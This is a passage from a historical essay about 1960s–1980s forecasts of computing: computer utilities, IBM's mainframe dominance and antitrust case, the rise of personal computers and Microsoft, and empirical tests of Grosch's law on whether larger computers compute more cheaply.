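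Grosch's law doesn't imply a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two can. The court's statement of the law as a fact is therefore compatible with the account in History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1970-1971*, which says everyone agreed that data processing lacked the economies of scale of a natural monopoly such as local telephone service. At the 1966 price, a 7094 cost about $870,000 a year to rent, and *Business Week* estimated that the time-sharing market was worth $20 million in 1968. Even if each firm needed a machine of that size to compete, the market's revenue would have covered the rent on about twenty of them.

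The FCC's decision also had effects long after people stopped talking about computer utilities. Cannon (2003) argues in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that this inquiry and the two that followed it contributed to the success of the internet.

### Forecasts of small computers

Other forecasters of the 1960s expected small, cheap computers, and several of them worked at RAND, as Baran did. *Are small, free-standing computers here to stay?* (1965), a short RAND paper, noted that the computing power a dollar could buy in a small machine was rising rapidly, and that a small machine was already better than a large time-sharing system for some projects. The paper speculated that people would eventually have their own machines and connect them to a large central computer for short bursts. That arrangement is closer to how people use computers now than anything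 in Greenberger's article.

Willis Ware presented a broader forecast to RAND's trustees and an Air Force advisory group in November 1965. In *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact*, Ware (1966) compared RAND's 1953 computer with a new one. The old machine weighed about 5,000 pounds and used 40 kilowatts, while the new one weighed about 50 pounds, used 150 watts and ran about ten times as fast. Ware expected integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, to continue the trend. Manufacturers could fit about 3,000 circuit elements into a square inch, and he expected 200,000 by the early 1970s. From then on, he predicted, computers would be "small, powerful, plentiful, and inexpensive". A user might have a terminal connected to a central machine, "or he may own a small personal machine". Ware imagined a student's computer as perhaps the size of a small cereal box.

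According to the trend charts Ware used, the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen by a factor of about 300 in ten years and would do so again by 1975. If that applied to a whole machine, one as powerful as a 7094 would rent for about $240 a month in 1975. At that price it would hardly matter that the machine was idle 98 percent of the time, especially if the alternative was an hour on the telephone every day. Ware didn't draw this conclusion. In *The Computer in Your Future* (1967), a popular version of the talk, he still predicted both small, inexpensive computers and computing power available like telephone service. Fano came close the same year. Efficient use had been a large part of the original case for sharing computers, but he wrote that they were now so cheap that using them efficiently "need no longer be an overriding consideration".

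Herman Kahn, who ran the Hudson Institute, a research group that studied the future, also gets credit for predicting home computers. N.Z. Press Association's *Year 2000*, a news report from August 1967, includes them among the 100 innovations he thought likely within 33 years. But the report doesn't define the term, and in 1967 many people would have called a terminal in the living room a home computer. The list also included pocket telephones, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. With 100 entries, some were likely to be right. Ware's forecast is more impressive because he explained why computers would shrink and by how much, though he also expected people to know how to control the weather by the mid-1980s.

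### Which parts came true

Greenberger ended by forecasting that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an interactive computer service from an information utility might be as commonplace by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. About four in five American households had a telephone in 1964. Fewer than half had internet access in 2000, and the share reached four in five only in the mid-2010s. So even if we count the internet as an information utility, his date was about fifteen years too early.

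He was very good at predicting what people would do with computers. He expected them to shop from catalogues at a home terminal and to use libraries from home or the office. They would pay with a card that the shop put into a terminal, and a central computer would check their balance and record the sale. All of this is now ordinary. He also foresaw that a company could charge for handling a payment and then sell the data about it. But he thought cards could nearly eliminate cash, which is still in use in 2026. He also thought that computers monitoring credit and markets might almost stabilize the American economy, which hasn't happened.

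McCarthy predicted well on a similar subject. In a 1970 talk, published as McCarthy (1972), he discussed home terminals that would connect to a time-shared computer holding all books, newspapers, catalogs and airline schedules. In notes he added thirty years later, he claimed "quite a few prophet points" for the paper, though some of the improvements it called for had still not arrived.

The utility advocates were mostly wrong about who would own the computers. Someone buying a book online in 2000 typically used a personal computer with its own processor and disk. The bookshop and the customer's bank each ran their own machines or paid another firm to run them. These computers exchanged messages over a network, much as Fano had imagined for utilities owned by different companies. No regulated monopoly sold computing to the public, nor did one or two giant firms do most of it. But cloud computing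 later moved a large part of it back into the data centers of a few companies.

Online shopping needed shared data and a network that reached people's homes, but not shared processors. Greenberger and Fano expected all three to come together because in the 1960s a household could get computing only by sharing a machine. At a Project MAC anniversary in 1988, Dennis told his colleagues that the computers of the day did not realize their original vision, but that he still expected somebody to build the computer utility. He quoted both remarks in a 2003 essay for his MIT class's fiftieth reunion.

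## The view that mainframe makers would keep the market

Greenberger thought one or two giant firms might come to dominate the sale of computing over wires. Others expected IBM, with a few much smaller rivals, to go on supplying most of the world's computers, however people came to use them. This forecast was only about who would supply computers, so it could have come true whether the world had a few thousand machines or a hundred million. It held for about twenty years, and much longer for mainframes.

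### IBM and its rivals

By the mid-1950s IBM had about 85 percent of the American computer market, and it kept that share for three decades, excluding personal computers, according to *IBM and its Imitators* (Usselman, 1993). *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (Wu, 2020) lists IBM's seven American competitors in the mid-1960s, nicknamed the seven dwarfs: Burroughs, Univac, NCR, Control Data, General Electric, RCA and Honeywell. General Electric and RCA were big, wealthy electronics companies, but both had given up making mainframes by the early 1970s.

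Other estimates of IBM's share were lower. The US Justice Department put it at 74 percent in 1969. According to a student project at Stanford University, IBM's lawyers used a much broader measure, the revenue of the hundred largest computer companies, and argued that IBM's share had fallen from nearly 60 percent to 40 percent over twenty years. Much of the disagreement was about what counted as the computer market, and whether the forecast came true would also depend on that definition.

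Few people published this forecast with a number and a date. But IBM's leaders thought the mainframe era would last forever, according to *IBM*, a Times Higher Education review of James Cortada's history of the company. The government's lawyers also seem to have expected IBM's dominance to last, since they would have had little reason to spend years trying to break up a monopoly they thought was about to disappear.

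### The antitrust suit

The Justice Department sued IBM on January 17, 1969, the last full business day of the Johnson administration. It accused the company of monopolizing the market for general-purpose computers and asked the court to consider breaking it up.

IBM charged a single price for a computer, its programs and the help of IBM's staff. According to *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* (Dale, 1969), the government argued that this let IBM give extra help to selected customers and held back independent software companies. The government also accused IBM of selling some models at unusually low profit wherever a competitor was doing well, and of announcing others that it knew it probably couldn't finish on time. A customer who believed such an announcement might wait for the IBM machine instead of buying a rival's. IBM replied that the industry had attracted more than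 60 manufacturers of computer systems and about 4,000 related businesses.

The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. In January 1982 William Baxter, the head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, dropped the case. The department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) quotes him as saying that IBM still had "a very substantial market share" and had obtained it legally. He thought the evidence of unlawful practices was very weak, and a monopoly is not in itself illegal.

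A newspaper report from that week, *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*, gave a different impression. It is compatible with Usselman's steady 85 percent, because IBM had kept its share of mainframes, but by 1982 other companies were selling huge numbers of smaller computers.

### Why customers stayed with IBM

IBM's best protection was its customers' software. In the 1960s a program written for one company's computers usually wouldn't run on another's. A company renting an IBM computer for $240,000 a year would save $48,000 a year by switching to an equally good machine that rented for 20 percent less. But if its programs took 20 programmers a year to rewrite, at $15,000 each, switching would cost $300,000. The company would need more than six years to recover that, and by then both machines would be out of date. For the switch to pay for itself in three years,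 the rival would have to charge about 42 percent less than IBM.

Leaving also became more expensive every year, because customers kept writing programs. In 1964 IBM gave them another reason to stay when it announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same software. A customer who outgrew one model could move to a bigger one without rewriting all its programs.

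This didn't protect every part of IBM's business. Other companies soon made disk drives and similar equipment that plugged into a System/360, and customers could buy these without changing any programs. Their software tied them to the System/360 design, and only indirectly to IBM.

Research was expensive too, and IBM could spread the cost over far more sales. If IBM had 70 percent of the market and seven rivals shared the rest equally, each rival would have about 4 percent. To match IBM's research budget, a rival would have to spend about sixteen times as large a share of its revenue as IBM did.

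The sales force was just as hard to copy. Usselman argues that IBM's earlier business in punched-card machines had prepared it unusually well for computers. Its salesmen knew how to fit equipment to each customer's work, and its engineers were used to adapting and repairing it. In the 1950s the Air Force chose IBM to build the computers for SAGE, a huge air defense system, because of IBM's experience with assembly and service. Many businesses had never used a computer and needed the same sort of help, so a rival couldn't win them over with a better machine alone.

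Anyone who looked at this evidence in 1970 had good reason to expect IBM to keep the mainframe market. But they wrongly assumed that mainframes would remain most of the computer market.

### How challengers got in

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein explain in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999) how IBM could be so secure and still lose its dominance of the industry. They divide the industry into segments by kind of buyer. Mainframes served the central computing departments of large organizations, minicomputers served laboratories and factories, and personal computers served individuals. Within each segment, buyers and manufacturers settle on a few platforms, which are standard sets of components and software that many of them build on, such as the System/360.

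A segment has room for only a few platforms because each one needs enough users to pay for its software and hardware. Suppose a typical program costs $500,000 to write and earns $100 a copy, and one computer owner in a hundred buys it. The program needs 5,000 buyers to break even, so the platform needs 500,000 owners. If the segment has two million computers, it can support at most four platforms.

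A segment doesn't necessarily become less concentrated as it grows, because a bigger market justifies spending more to make a better product. If the segment grew to 20 million computers and the typical program came to cost $5 million to make, a platform would need five million owners. There would again be room for only four platforms, whereas there would be room for forty if program costs hadn't risen.

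Platforms also last a long time. Users have invested in programs and training, and software companies write for the platform that already has the most users, so nobody wants to be the first to leave. Buyers can also replace one part at a time, so a platform can survive long after all its original components are obsolete. A company might get a faster processor and keep its disk drives and programs, then replace the drives a few years later.

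New platforms usually started in segments that the established companies didn't serve. Buyers there had no old programs to rewrite, so the incumbent's main advantage was worth little. The challenger could earn money and attract software companies for years without competing directly with the incumbent. By the time its machines were good enough to do some of the incumbent's work, it had paid for most of its research and built up loyal customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein think this happened to mainframes around 1990, when businesses began moving some of their work to networks of smaller computers.

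This account explains how IBM could keep 85 percent of one segment while losing its dominance of the industry. But it came after most of the events, and it doesn't predict when a new segment will appear or whether its products will ever be good enough to threaten the old one. An investor who understood it in 1970 still wouldn't have known to invest in personal computers.

Minicomputers fit the pattern well. Their early buyers were mostly scientists and engineers who could write their own programs, so the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) didn't need a sales and service organization like IBM's. Mainframe sales were still growing in 1977, because most minicomputers had gone to people who would never have bought a mainframe.

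### Ken Olsen on computers in the home

By then DEC was itself an established company with a market to protect. Its co-founder and president, Ken Olsen, supposedly said in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. People often quote this to show how badly industry leaders misjudged the personal computer.

The evidence for the remark is poor. Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found no record of it from 1977 or soon after, even in *Time*, which supposedly printed it. In the same email discussion, O'Toole (2016) traced it to David Ahl, who in 1982 gave it to the compilers of a book of mistaken expert opinions. They reported that Olsen had said it at a World Future Society convention in Boston. In a 1984 magazine article, also based on Ahl's memory, Olsen says much the same thing at a DEC meeting about Ahl's own plan to sell personal computers.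 Ahl remembered the remark as ending his plan, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

Olsen said in 2000 that he had meant a central computer that would run the whole household, including the lights and the meals, which people often imagined in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought nobody would want one. For example, someone who took food from the refrigerator at night shouldn't have to report it to the computer to avoid upsetting the meal plan. He also said that his family had used computers at home almost from the start. Snopes, a fact-checking website, accepts this explanation. Olsen gave it more than twenty years after the remark and had an obvious interest in it, but it fits a talk to a society of futurists. If the remark was about Ahl's plan, it was a much worse mistake.

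Olsen may have made a clearer forecast in 1983. In an excerpt from *Business Week* that O'Toole found but hadn't yet checked against the printed magazine, Olsen predicts that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business". He argued that office workers want to share files and need a multi-user system, so minicomputers would become more important than ever. He was right about what office workers wanted, but a network of personal computers could provide it.

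### From hobbyists to offices

The first personal computers came from outside the computer industry. In January 1975 *Popular Electronics* advertised the Altair 8800, a kit from a small company in Albuquerque that had been selling calculators and was deep in debt. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021) reports that its owner, Ed Roberts, had persuaded Intel to sell him microprocessors for $75 each instead of the list price of $360. This let him sell the whole kit for $379. Roberts had promised his bank 400 sales and got about 4,000 orders.

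An assembled Altair was a box with lights and switches but no keyboard, screen or software. IBM's customers would have had no use for it. But it had slots for extra circuit boards, and because Roberts couldn't afford to make many himself, other small companies and hobbyists did. Some later made whole computers that took the same boards. In January 1977 members of the Homebrew Computer Club, a hobbyists' group near Stanford, owned 181 computers, of which 76 were Altairs or a close copy called the IMSAI. The club's unofficial leader, Lee Felsenstein, was sure that the Altair's design had won and its competitors were doomed.

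He was wrong within a year. In 1977 Radio Shack, Commodore and Apple released finished machines for people who didn't want to build their own, and none of them used the Altair's design. Hobbyists had invested in Altair boards, but hobbyists were a tiny part of the potential market, and the new customers had no boards to replace. Established companies had missed this chance too. Hewlett-Packard employed Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's computers, and turned down the first computer he designed for Apple.

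In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a personal computer, and it became the Apple II's most important business program. It showed a grid of numbers and formulas, and when the user changed one number, it recalculated all the others that depended on it. A manager could try ten versions of a budget in an afternoon without asking the computer department. Few managers had ever had a program like this, so their companies' existing mainframe programs didn't matter. By mid-1984 customers had bought more than 700,000 copies.

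Apple's revenue rose from $750,000 in fiscal 1977 to almost $8 million in 1978, before VisiCalc's release, so VisiCalc can't explain the company's early success. Revenue then rose to $48 million in 1979 and $117 million in 1980. VisiCalc probably mattered more for who bought the computers, because it gave offices a reason to buy a machine that had mostly appealed to enthusiasts.

### The IBM PC

In 1980, IBM decided to enter the market. William Lowe, who led the project at first, told top management that the company's culture made it impossible to build a personal computer in the usual way. The managers gave him a year and let his group in Florida work outside the normal bureaucracy. The group bought most of the parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel, disk drives from Tandon and a power supply from Zenith. IBM's own factories had to bid for the work just as outside suppliers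 did. Microsoft, a small software company that had started by writing a programming language for the Altair, supplied the operating system.

IBM introduced the PC in 1981, and sales exceeded its forecasts by about 500 percent. In 1983 it sold 670,000 PCs for $2.7 billion and had 26 percent of the market. The forecast that mainframe makers would keep the market now seemed to be coming true for personal computers as well. Creative Computing (1984) wrote that IBM "now calls the tune for the entire industry".

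But IBM's rivals could buy nearly all the same parts. The main exception was IBM's copyrighted BIOS, a small built-in program that connected the operating system to the hardware. Compaq, a new company in Texas, wrote a BIOS that did the same job, using engineers who had never seen IBM's code. Other companies also found legal ways to do this. By 1986 they were selling more than half of all IBM-compatible computers. That year Compaq released a machine with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did, and later manufacturers copied Compaq's machine rather than IBM's, according to the technology writer Cringely in *Chapter Fourteen*.

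In *Big Blue*, DeLamarter (1986), a former government economist on the IBM antitrust case, still warned of IBM's "stranglehold on the Information Society". Kirkus Reviews (1986) thought his fears were overblown because IBM's rivals already had more than half of the corporate PC market.

Customers' investment in software had protected IBM's mainframe business, but it worked against IBM in personal computers. Customers who had invested in programs for the IBM PC could keep using them on Compaq's machines. The IBM PC design lasted for decades after IBM lost control of it.

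### Antitrust and the Microsoft contract

IBM might have kept more of the market if the government hadn't sued. Wu argues that the case changed the company's behavior in two important ways, although the government never won it.

Late in 1968, before the government sued, Thomas Watson Jr. decided that IBM would price its software separately from its hardware, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. IBM had been under investigation since at least 1967, and its lawyer Burke Marshall had warned that the company would lose if it had to defend its single price for both. On June 23, 1969, IBM offered seventeen programs under separate leases. Some economists later argued that IBM mainly wanted to cut the cost of supporting its customers, but Wu thinks Watson's autobiography settles that the motive was to avoid a lawsuit. The timing supports Wu, since Dale reported in January 1969 that IBM had already announced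 that it would change its pricing.

IBM's decision to price software separately gave independent companies a better chance to sell software for mainframes, but it is harder to show that it helped create the personal computer. Hobbyists had never rented a mainframe from IBM, and they would have needed software for their own machines whatever IBM charged. The decision may have made people more used to paying for software, but it probably had little influence compared with the price of microprocessors.

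The contract with Microsoft is more puzzling. Microsoft bought an operating system from another Seattle company, finished it and supplied it to IBM, but kept the right to sell it to other computer makers. Without that right, Compaq couldn't have offered the same system. The usual explanation is that IBM was in a hurry and didn't see the PC as a threat to its main business. Wu points out that an exclusive license would have taken no longer. He cites historians who think IBM was afraid of giving the government more evidence or provoking lawsuits from software companies. IBM had reason to be careful, having faced a dozen antitrust suits since 1968, according to Reason's *IBM* (1974).

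Wu himself reports that IBM had offered to buy a competing operating system, CP/M, outright. A company afraid to own an operating system wouldn't have done that. Fear of antitrust action explains a later decision better. In 1986, four years after the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM, Bill Gates offered the company 10 percent of Microsoft, and it declined. Lowe said IBM didn't want people to think it dominated the PC market too thoroughly.

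The suit may also have raised computer prices, as Levy and Weizer argue in *System Error*. If IBM did charge more because of the case, that would have hurt its customers but made it easier for competitors to undercut IBM.

A stricter contract might have kept IBM in control of the PC for several more years, but it wouldn't have put computing back on mainframes. Apple, Radio Shack and Commodore were selling personal computers before IBM started, and customers would have kept buying them. The antitrust case probably affected which companies supplied personal computers much more than whether people owned them.

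### What the forecasters got right

IBM kept the mainframe market and still sells mainframes in 2026. In the 1990s it asked a court to end a 1956 antitrust settlement that still restricted its business. The Department of Justice agreed that the settlement had achieved its purpose in most markets, but made an exception for the System/360 and its successors, along with one line of smaller computers. A judge ended the remaining restrictions in stages, beginning in 1997, as Trade Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1997) records. In 2010 the European Commission was investigating complaints about IBM's conduct in the mainframe market.

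IBM kept the market, but its business still declined sharply from 1990 to 1992, after its annual revenue had peaked at $69 billion in the late 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *As IBM Faltered, `the Slide Shows Grew Slicker'* partly blamed IBM managers who held back the company's more powerful desktop machines to protect profitable mainframe sales.

The forecasters were also right that a few firms would have great power over the supply of computers, though they named the wrong firms. As clone makers multiplied, assembling PCs became a competitive business with low profits. Langlois argues that in a system like the PC, a company can earn unusually high profits only if it controls a part that has no good substitute. Those parts were the operating system, which most PC makers bought from Microsoft, and the processor, which most bought from Intel. The New York Review of Books reported that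 Intel made the main chips for most personal computers other than Apple's Macintosh.

Microsoft's position was even stronger than Intel's. Several other companies made processors that ran the same programs as Intel's, but copying Windows closely enough to run all its software was much harder, and every new program written for Windows made it harder still. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems.

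Manufacturers shipped 134 million PCs in 2000, and most of them ran Windows. A prediction in 1970 that one American firm would supply an essential part of most computers in 2000 would have been right, but that firm, Microsoft, wasn't founded until 1975.

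## Whether a larger machine computes more cheaply

The case for computer utilities depended partly on the belief that large computers do more work per dollar than small ones. If they did, it was also reasonable to expect the makers of large machines to keep most of the market. The evidence for this belief was good in the 1960s but had mostly gone by the late 1980s, for reasons that have more to do with making chips than with building computers.

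### Grosch's law as a formula

In 1953, Herbert Grosch, an early computer specialist, published his rule that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one has to do it a hundred times as fast. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* quotes the passage. In his example, Grosch put the cost of a multiplication on a desk calculator at four cents. A big computer could do a million multiplications in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent, which made it 100 times as cheap. A clerk with a desk calculator could do about 60 an hour, so the computer was nearly 17,000 times as fast. By Grosch's rule it should have been about 130 times as cheap, which is fairly close to his example.

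If a machine is a hundred times as fast and each calculation costs a tenth as much, the machine must cost ten times as much. Performance therefore rises with the square of the price:

performance = k × price^g, where g = 2

The constant k depends on the technology of the day, and it rises as technology improves. The exponent g measures economies of scale.

Suppose an organization has a budget B. One large machine gives it k × B^g. If it buys n equal machines instead, each costs B/n, and together they give

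n × k × (B/n)^g = k × B^g × n^(1−g)

So splitting the budget multiplies total performance by n^(1−g). For ten machines, the result depends on g as follows:

- g = 2: 10^(−1) = 0.1
- g = 1: 10^0 = 1
- g = 0.8: 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58

If g is 2, ten departments that each buy their own machine give up 90 percent of the computing they could have had by sharing one. The expense or inconvenience of sharing would have to be very large to outweigh that loss, so Grosch's law implies centralization, at least in the number and location of machines. If g is 1, the departments lose no computing by separating, and they can decide on other grounds, such as who controls the machine. If g is 0.8, they get 58 percent more computing by separating and would need a special reason to share.

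A larger machine can be worth using even when it costs more per calculation, because some jobs don't divide into parts that separate machines can do at the same time. Sharpe (1969), in *The Economics of Computers*, written for RAND, gives the example of controlling a complex missile system, where a fast answer may justify the higher cost.

Even if Grosch's law holds, a small firm can spend less by buying a small machine. If g is 2, a computer with a hundredth of a large machine's performance costs a tenth as much. A firm that needs no more than that is better off buying the small computer, even though it pays ten times as much per calculation. It can get the large machine's lower cost per calculation only by sharing the machine with other firms, which is why the rule mattered so much to the advocates of computer utilities.

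### Tests in the 1960s

Grosch's own evidence was thin. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a column for Computerwoche, he recalled that about 25 years earlier, in 1949 or 1950, he had plotted "my paltry points" on scrap paper. The points included log tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and a few early computers, and some of the costs were wild guesses. So his line compared old methods with new ones at least as much as small machines with large ones, whereas a buyer in 1965 needed to know whether the larger machines on sale that year were better value.

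Knight's *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966) was the first thorough attempt to find out whether larger computers compute more cheaply. Knight collected data on 225 computers released between 1944 and 1963. He used each machine's technical specifications to estimate how many operations it could do per second, weighting each type of operation by how often real programs used it. He based the weights for scientific work on about 15 million operations on two IBM computers. He then adjusted the result for memory size, relying on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other experts. He used rent as the measure of cost. Because computers were also improving quickly, he let the curve relating performance to cost shift from one period to the next, which separated economies of scale from general progress. He concluded that Grosch's law was approximately right.

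Two machines from his data show how large the effect could be. IBM brought out the small 1620 in October 1959 and the large 7090 a month later. By Knight's figures, the 7090 cost 34 times as much per second and was about 1,030 times as fast at scientific work, close to the 1,156 times (34 squared) that Grosch's law predicts. A dollar bought about 30 times as much computing on the 7090 as on the 1620.

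The law failed for the very largest machines. IBM's Stretch, released in 1961, cost 4.7 times as much as the 7090. Under the law, it should have been 22 times as fast, but it was only 3.8 times as fast, so it did less work per dollar than a machine that was a year and a half older. Knight found the same problem with the computers of the SAGE air defense system and with Univac's LARC. He concluded that the technology of any period sets a limit on performance, and that getting close to that limit is very expensive.

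In a 1966 comparison that Sharpe describes, Martin Solomon removed most of the differences in technology and programming by using five models from the same family, IBM's System/360. The largest model, the 75, rented for ten times as much as the smallest, the 30. Multiplying matrices cost 8.6 times as much per calculation on the 30 as on the 75, but scanning text cost only 2.1 times as much. The second-largest model, the 65, scanned text for about 30 percent less per unit of work than the 75, so economies of scale for that job ended before the top of the range.

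Sharpe also reports a second study by Knight and one by Susan Allerdice and two colleagues. Allerdice's group used published estimates of how long various machines took to do six standard jobs. The table gives g for each test, rounded to one decimal place.

| Test | Computers | Type of work | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, first study | 225 models, 1944–1963 | Scientific | 1.9 |
| | | Commercial | 2.2 |
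| Knight, second study | 111 models, 1962–1966 | Scientific | 3.1 |
| | | Commercial | 2.5 |
| Solomon | 5 System/360 models | Matrix multiplication | 2.0 |
| | | Square roots | 2.1 |
| | | Mixed scientific | 1.6 |
| | | Text scanning | 1.5 |
| Allerdice and colleagues | 22 models | Matrix inversion | 3.8 |
| | 9 models | Statistics | 2.2 |
| | 67 models | Sorting | 1.4 |

All the values are above 1, but they vary widely. The large machines usually had their biggest advantage in heavy arithmetic and a smaller one in the sorting and scanning that took up much of a business computer's time. An average near 2 is therefore a poor guide for a company that mostly processes invoices.

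Rent was only part of the cost of running a computer, which also required staff, supplies and air conditioning. Selwyn's MIT thesis, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970), examined these costs at 1,039 federal government computer installations. Average rent at the largest installations was about 81 times that in the second-smallest of eight size classes, but average total cost was only 27 times as high. Selwyn estimated that total cost rises with rent to the power 0.77. If performance rises with the square of rent, it rises with total cost to the power 2 ÷ 0.77, or about 2.6. He fitted this curve to the averages of the eight classes, which hides a lot of variation between installations, but the overall difference is too large to be an artifact of the method.

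Selwyn's other test, which used data on nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries, is less convincing. He reasoned that if large computers had no advantage, an industry with plants twice as big would have computers twice as powerful. He found that they were only about 35 percent more powerful. He inferred that smaller firms were already buying more powerful computers than they needed because larger models were better value. But if large computers had no advantage, a firm that doubled in size could just as well buy a second computer like its first, and the average power per computer wouldn't rise. So the 35 percent figure is weak evidence either way.

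### Objections to the tests

All these tests used the prices that customers paid, because nobody outside the manufacturers knew what the machines cost to build. Sharpe mentions a suggestion that Grosch's law held only because manufacturers used it to set their prices, and Knight suspected some bias of this kind in his own data. Grosch agreed in his column that pricing had helped make his rule a self-fulfilling prophecy, though he didn't think this was the whole explanation. Selwyn thought competition made it unlikely that the whole industry deliberately priced by the rule, but he considered it plausible that one company would do so within its product line. Solomon's test is the most vulnerable to this objection, since IBM set all five prices.

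A forecaster in 1965, unlike a customer, needed to know why large machines were better value. If the advantage came only from how manufacturers set prices, it would disappear as soon as a competitor sold small machines for less. Suppose a large computer costs $1 million to build and sells for $2 million. Under Grosch's law, a computer with a hundredth of its performance sells for $200,000. If manufacturing has no economies of scale, the small computer costs only $10,000 to build. A new company could then sell it for $20,000, with the same markup as on the large computer, and it would do as much work per dollar as the large one.

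Grosch's law can also be an artifact of how performance is defined. Sharpe imagines putting two identical computers in a box and calling them one machine. The price, memory and number of operations per second all double. If performance means memory multiplied by speed, it quadruples, as Grosch's law predicts, though nothing has become more efficient. Knight's measure has a milder form of this problem, because he multiplied speed by the square root of memory for scientific work and by the cube root for commercial work. By his formula, the box would have 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times the scientific performance of one computer, which corresponds to a g of 1.5. For commercial work, g would be about 1.3. Knight may still have been right to give memory extra weight, since a machine with too little of it had to split large problems into pieces. But part of his result came from the experts' opinions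 about memory, not from prices.

Knight and Solomon's method of fitting curves can also overstate economies of scale when the data are noisy. They estimated how price depends on performance, then inverted the equation to get g. If there are no economies of scale, g is really 1. But if the logarithms of price and performance vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, fitting price to performance gives a slope of 0.8, and inverting it gives a g of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Fitting performance to price instead gives a g of 0.8, which suggests diseconomies of scale. Knight's correlations were higher, at about 0.96 for scientific work and 0.85 for commercial work, so the choice of method can't explain most of his result. But it could easily determine whether a study with less variation in machine size finds economies of scale.

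Knight also excluded almost half of his 225 computers. After fitting the curves once, he dropped the machines that fell well short of the curve for their year and refitted the curves to the rest. This suited his aim of finding the best performance that money could buy, but it also made the pattern look neater than the market was. When Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* repeated the analysis with modern software, g came out at 2.4 for commercial work and 3.6 for scientific work for 1950 to 1961. The second figure is so far from Knight's 1.9 that the post suggests one of the two analyses may contain a mistake. Knight's decision to drop the weaker machines might explain some of the difference.

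These objections rule out Grosch's exponent of exactly 2, but large machines probably still had an advantage. Solomon's measure didn't include memory, and his lowest exponent was still about 1.5. At that exponent, ten small machines together have less than a third of the performance of one large machine that costs as much as all ten. The new analysis of Knight's data also gave higher exponents than Knight's own. In 1965, it was reasonable for someone with a fixed computing budget to believe that one big computer was the better buy.

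### The advantage disappears

Signs that this might change had already appeared in the 1960s. According to Sharpe, Fred Gruenberger, who wrote the short RAND paper on small free-standing computers, found that the work a dollar could buy had increased a thousandfold in ten years on small computers but only a hundredfold on large ones. If that continued, the large machines would lose nine-tenths of their advantage every ten years. An advantage of 30 to 1, like that of the 7090 over the 1620, would be gone in about fifteen years.

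Sharpe wasn't persuaded, which was sensible given the evidence he had. Gruenberger had drawn his line by eye through data for only 17 small computers, and Knight's much larger collection suggested that economies of scale were, if anything, growing. Yet Sharpe's own book contains another hint that they were shrinking. In a statistical study of 53 computers from the early 1960s, doubling all the measures of hardware raised the rent by only about 70 percent. In a similar study of 50 newer machines, it more than doubled the rent. Sharpe distrusted the later result, with good reason, because it also implied that customers paid less for a computer that could add faster.

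By the 1980s the tests were producing different results. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, but not between one size group and another. For example, suppose a $4,000 microcomputer is four times as fast as a $2,000 one, and a $4 million mainframe is four times as fast as a $2 million one. Grosch's law holds within both groups. But the $4 million mainframe costs 1,000 times as much as the $4,000 microcomputer, and if it is only 200 times as fast, the microcomputer does five times as much work per dollar. The best choice in this market is the most powerful machine in the cheapest group. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the slope of the relationship between cost and power also differed from one class of computer to another.

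Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further and found no economies of scale. In the formula, g was 1, so hardware prices no longer gave organizations a reason to centralize or decentralize. Researchers were still revising the method in 1992, when *Some new results in testing for economies of scale in computing* applied a new form of the statistical model to computers on sale in 1985 and 1988.

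These studies also relied on prices and regressions, so they are open to some of the same objections as the tests of the 1960s. According to Shape of Code, the public data from the years after Knight are too sparse for reliable analysis. It is therefore hard to say when g fell to 1, and it probably fell earlier for some types of work than for others. But the decline fits customers' behavior, since businesses began moving work from mainframes to networks of small computers around 1990.

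### How the microprocessor changed the exponent

Cheaper electronics can't explain the change by themselves, because mainframe makers could buy cheap components too. If every component had simply become a thousand times cheaper, k would have risen and g would have stayed the same. But g changed because a complete processor came to fit on one chip and manufacturers could sell millions of copies of it.

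Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in a 1965 article why chips would hold more and more components. Each chip needs a package and connections, which cost less per component when the chip holds more components. But a more crowded chip is more likely to have a defect that makes it useless. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put this number at about 50 in 1965 and expected it to rise quickly as manufacturing improved. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) recounts his prediction that the number on a chip would double every year, which implied about 65,000 by 1975.

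Moore also wrote that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". So he was confident that electronics would become much cheaper, but left open whether families would own computers or share them.

Flamm shows that each new generation of manufacturing equipment made the smallest features on a chip about 30 percent narrower, so a transistor took up half the area. Processing a given area of silicon cost only slightly more over the long run, so the cost of a transistor also fell by about half. Until the mid-1990s, a new generation arrived roughly every three years, so the cost fell by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, it would halve ten times in thirty years, to about a thousandth of the original cost.

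Once a whole processor fit on a chip, most of its cost was design, a fixed expense however many chips the company made. Suppose a microprocessor costs $10 million to design and $10 to manufacture. To break even, the company has to charge $1,010 per chip if it sells 10,000, but only $11 if it sells 10 million. Now suppose a mainframe's processor costs $50 million to design and $50,000 to build, and the company sells 1,000. Each costs $100,000, about 9,000 times as much as the $11 microprocessor. Unless it is also 9,000 times as fast, it does less work per dollar.

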